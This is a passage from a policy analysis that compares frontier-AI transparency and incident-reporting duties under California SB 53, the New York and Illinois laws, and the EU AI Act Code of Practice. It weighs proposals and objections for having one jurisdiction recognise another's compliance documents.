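| Must the developer send the state a copy? | No | Yes, at the same time as the federal report | No |

The wording suggests comparing requirements more than results, although "substantially" leaves some room. The second condition concerns only what the federal document is *intended* to do. Most of the financial regulators also relied on this meaning of "outcome".

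It is much harder to judge whether a whole rule is "stricter" than to compare a single feature. Suppose a federal rule required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that killed at least ten people. It would be stricter than SB 53 on timing and weaker on coverage, and the statute provides no way to weigh one against the other. The three states could also reach different conclusions about the same rule. A ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

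As with the SEC's orders, failing to meet the substituted standard breaches the home law. The standard can be federal guidance, which may not bind anyone by itself, but once a developer has declared that it will follow the guidance, departing from it violates California law. This answers the SEC's objection to relying on voluntary practice, at least until the developer withdraws its declaration.

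California expressly allows a federal standard that doesn't require reports to California. Extending that clause to foreign law would remove the main obstacle to accepting the EU's incident rule, but it would be poorly justified, because California can fairly expect federal authorities, but not the AI Office, to protect Californians. New York's version would be a better model for foreign rules because the state would still receive the report.

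All three agencies must act if a designated standard no longer qualifies, but none of the clauses sets a date for checking. A designation could therefore remain in force after the facts behind it have changed, as with the CFTC's 2013 findings.

### Proposals for recognition

The simplest proposal is to reuse documents, which requires no finding of equivalence. The Code lets a developer give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link, and all three states accept a transparency report within a larger document, such as the "system card" that often accompanies a new model. A developer could therefore write one report, send the full version to the AI Office and publish a version that meets the states' requirements.

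The same could work for incidents. In the hospital example, a single form filed by 9 a.m. on 4 March would meet all four deadlines. It would need everything the Code requires at that stage, plus the states' explanation of why the incident qualifies. The early deadline needn't be a problem, because the Code allows a developer to record that it doesn't yet have some of the information. Regulators could help by agreeing on the form's fields. In its draft guidance, the Commission already seeks to align incident reports for high-risk systems with an OECD framework.

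A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly went further and referred to EU law directly. One clause would treat a developer as complying with one of the bill's duties if its safety protocol was substantially similar to what the bill required and it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act. Article 56 is the legal basis for the Code. Requiring developers to "be bound" is sensible because the Code is voluntary, but the clause would accept the EU's requirements without anyone comparing them with the Illinois ones. SB 315 contains no such clause.

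California could instead extend its existing procedure to foreign law and add New York's copying rule. The trial assessment suggests starting with incidents, since the EU rule needs only a few additions there. The state would also need to keep its own requirements that developers report deception and warn of imminent danger.

The EU has no equivalence procedure for these model duties like the one it uses in finance, but it may not need one. Developers can show compliance by means other than the Code, so a developer could submit its California documents as part of its evidence. The Code also states in a recital that alternative methods with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" deserve recognition if they are more efficient. The recital is about better safety methods, not foreign law, and recitals explain the Code without creating duties. Still, it would be hard to reject a document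 just because a developer first wrote it to comply with California law.

Full mutual recognition, with each side accepting the other's model reports, looks much less promising because its effects would be quite unequal. California would get most of what it needs from the EU documents if they were published and it received copies, but the AI Office would lose the test results its supervision depends on.

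### Objections

The most serious objection is that the rules are too new for anyone to assess how they work in practice. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to enforce the EU duties for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. California's first annual summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027, New York's until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029. An assessor can compare the texts now, but can't yet tell whether officials read the reports or punish developers who leave things out. With so little evidence, the result could depend on which side has the burden of proof.

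This is a stronger reason to delay assessing incident reports than to delay assessing frameworks. Frameworks are largely public in California, so an assessor could already use the six questions that define the outcome of a disclosure duty to test what readers learn from them. Little of that test would depend on a record of fines.

There are also few shared standards to use as a benchmark. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, but doesn't specify which ones. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. Two developers could both follow the best practice they know and still use different tests and thresholds, so their reports would be hard to compare even under identical laws. Frontier AI disclosure doesn't yet have a detailed common standard like the one that helped four Asia-Pacific regulators compare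 their margin rules.

The laws may also change quickly. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. If California raised its training threshold to 10²⁷ operations and the EU kept 10²⁵, some developers would owe duties only in the EU, and a finding based on SB 53 would no longer help them. A federal law could make a finding based on state law pointless. Any finding would therefore need to expire early, perhaps after two years, and developers might reasonably decide that it wasn't worth changing their procedures.

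The savings are probably smaller than in finance. A swap dealer under two sets of rules may need separate databases and capital calculations, while an AI developer can run one set of safety tests and write up the results for several readers. Most of the remaining cost comes from sending extra copies and checking each law's wording.
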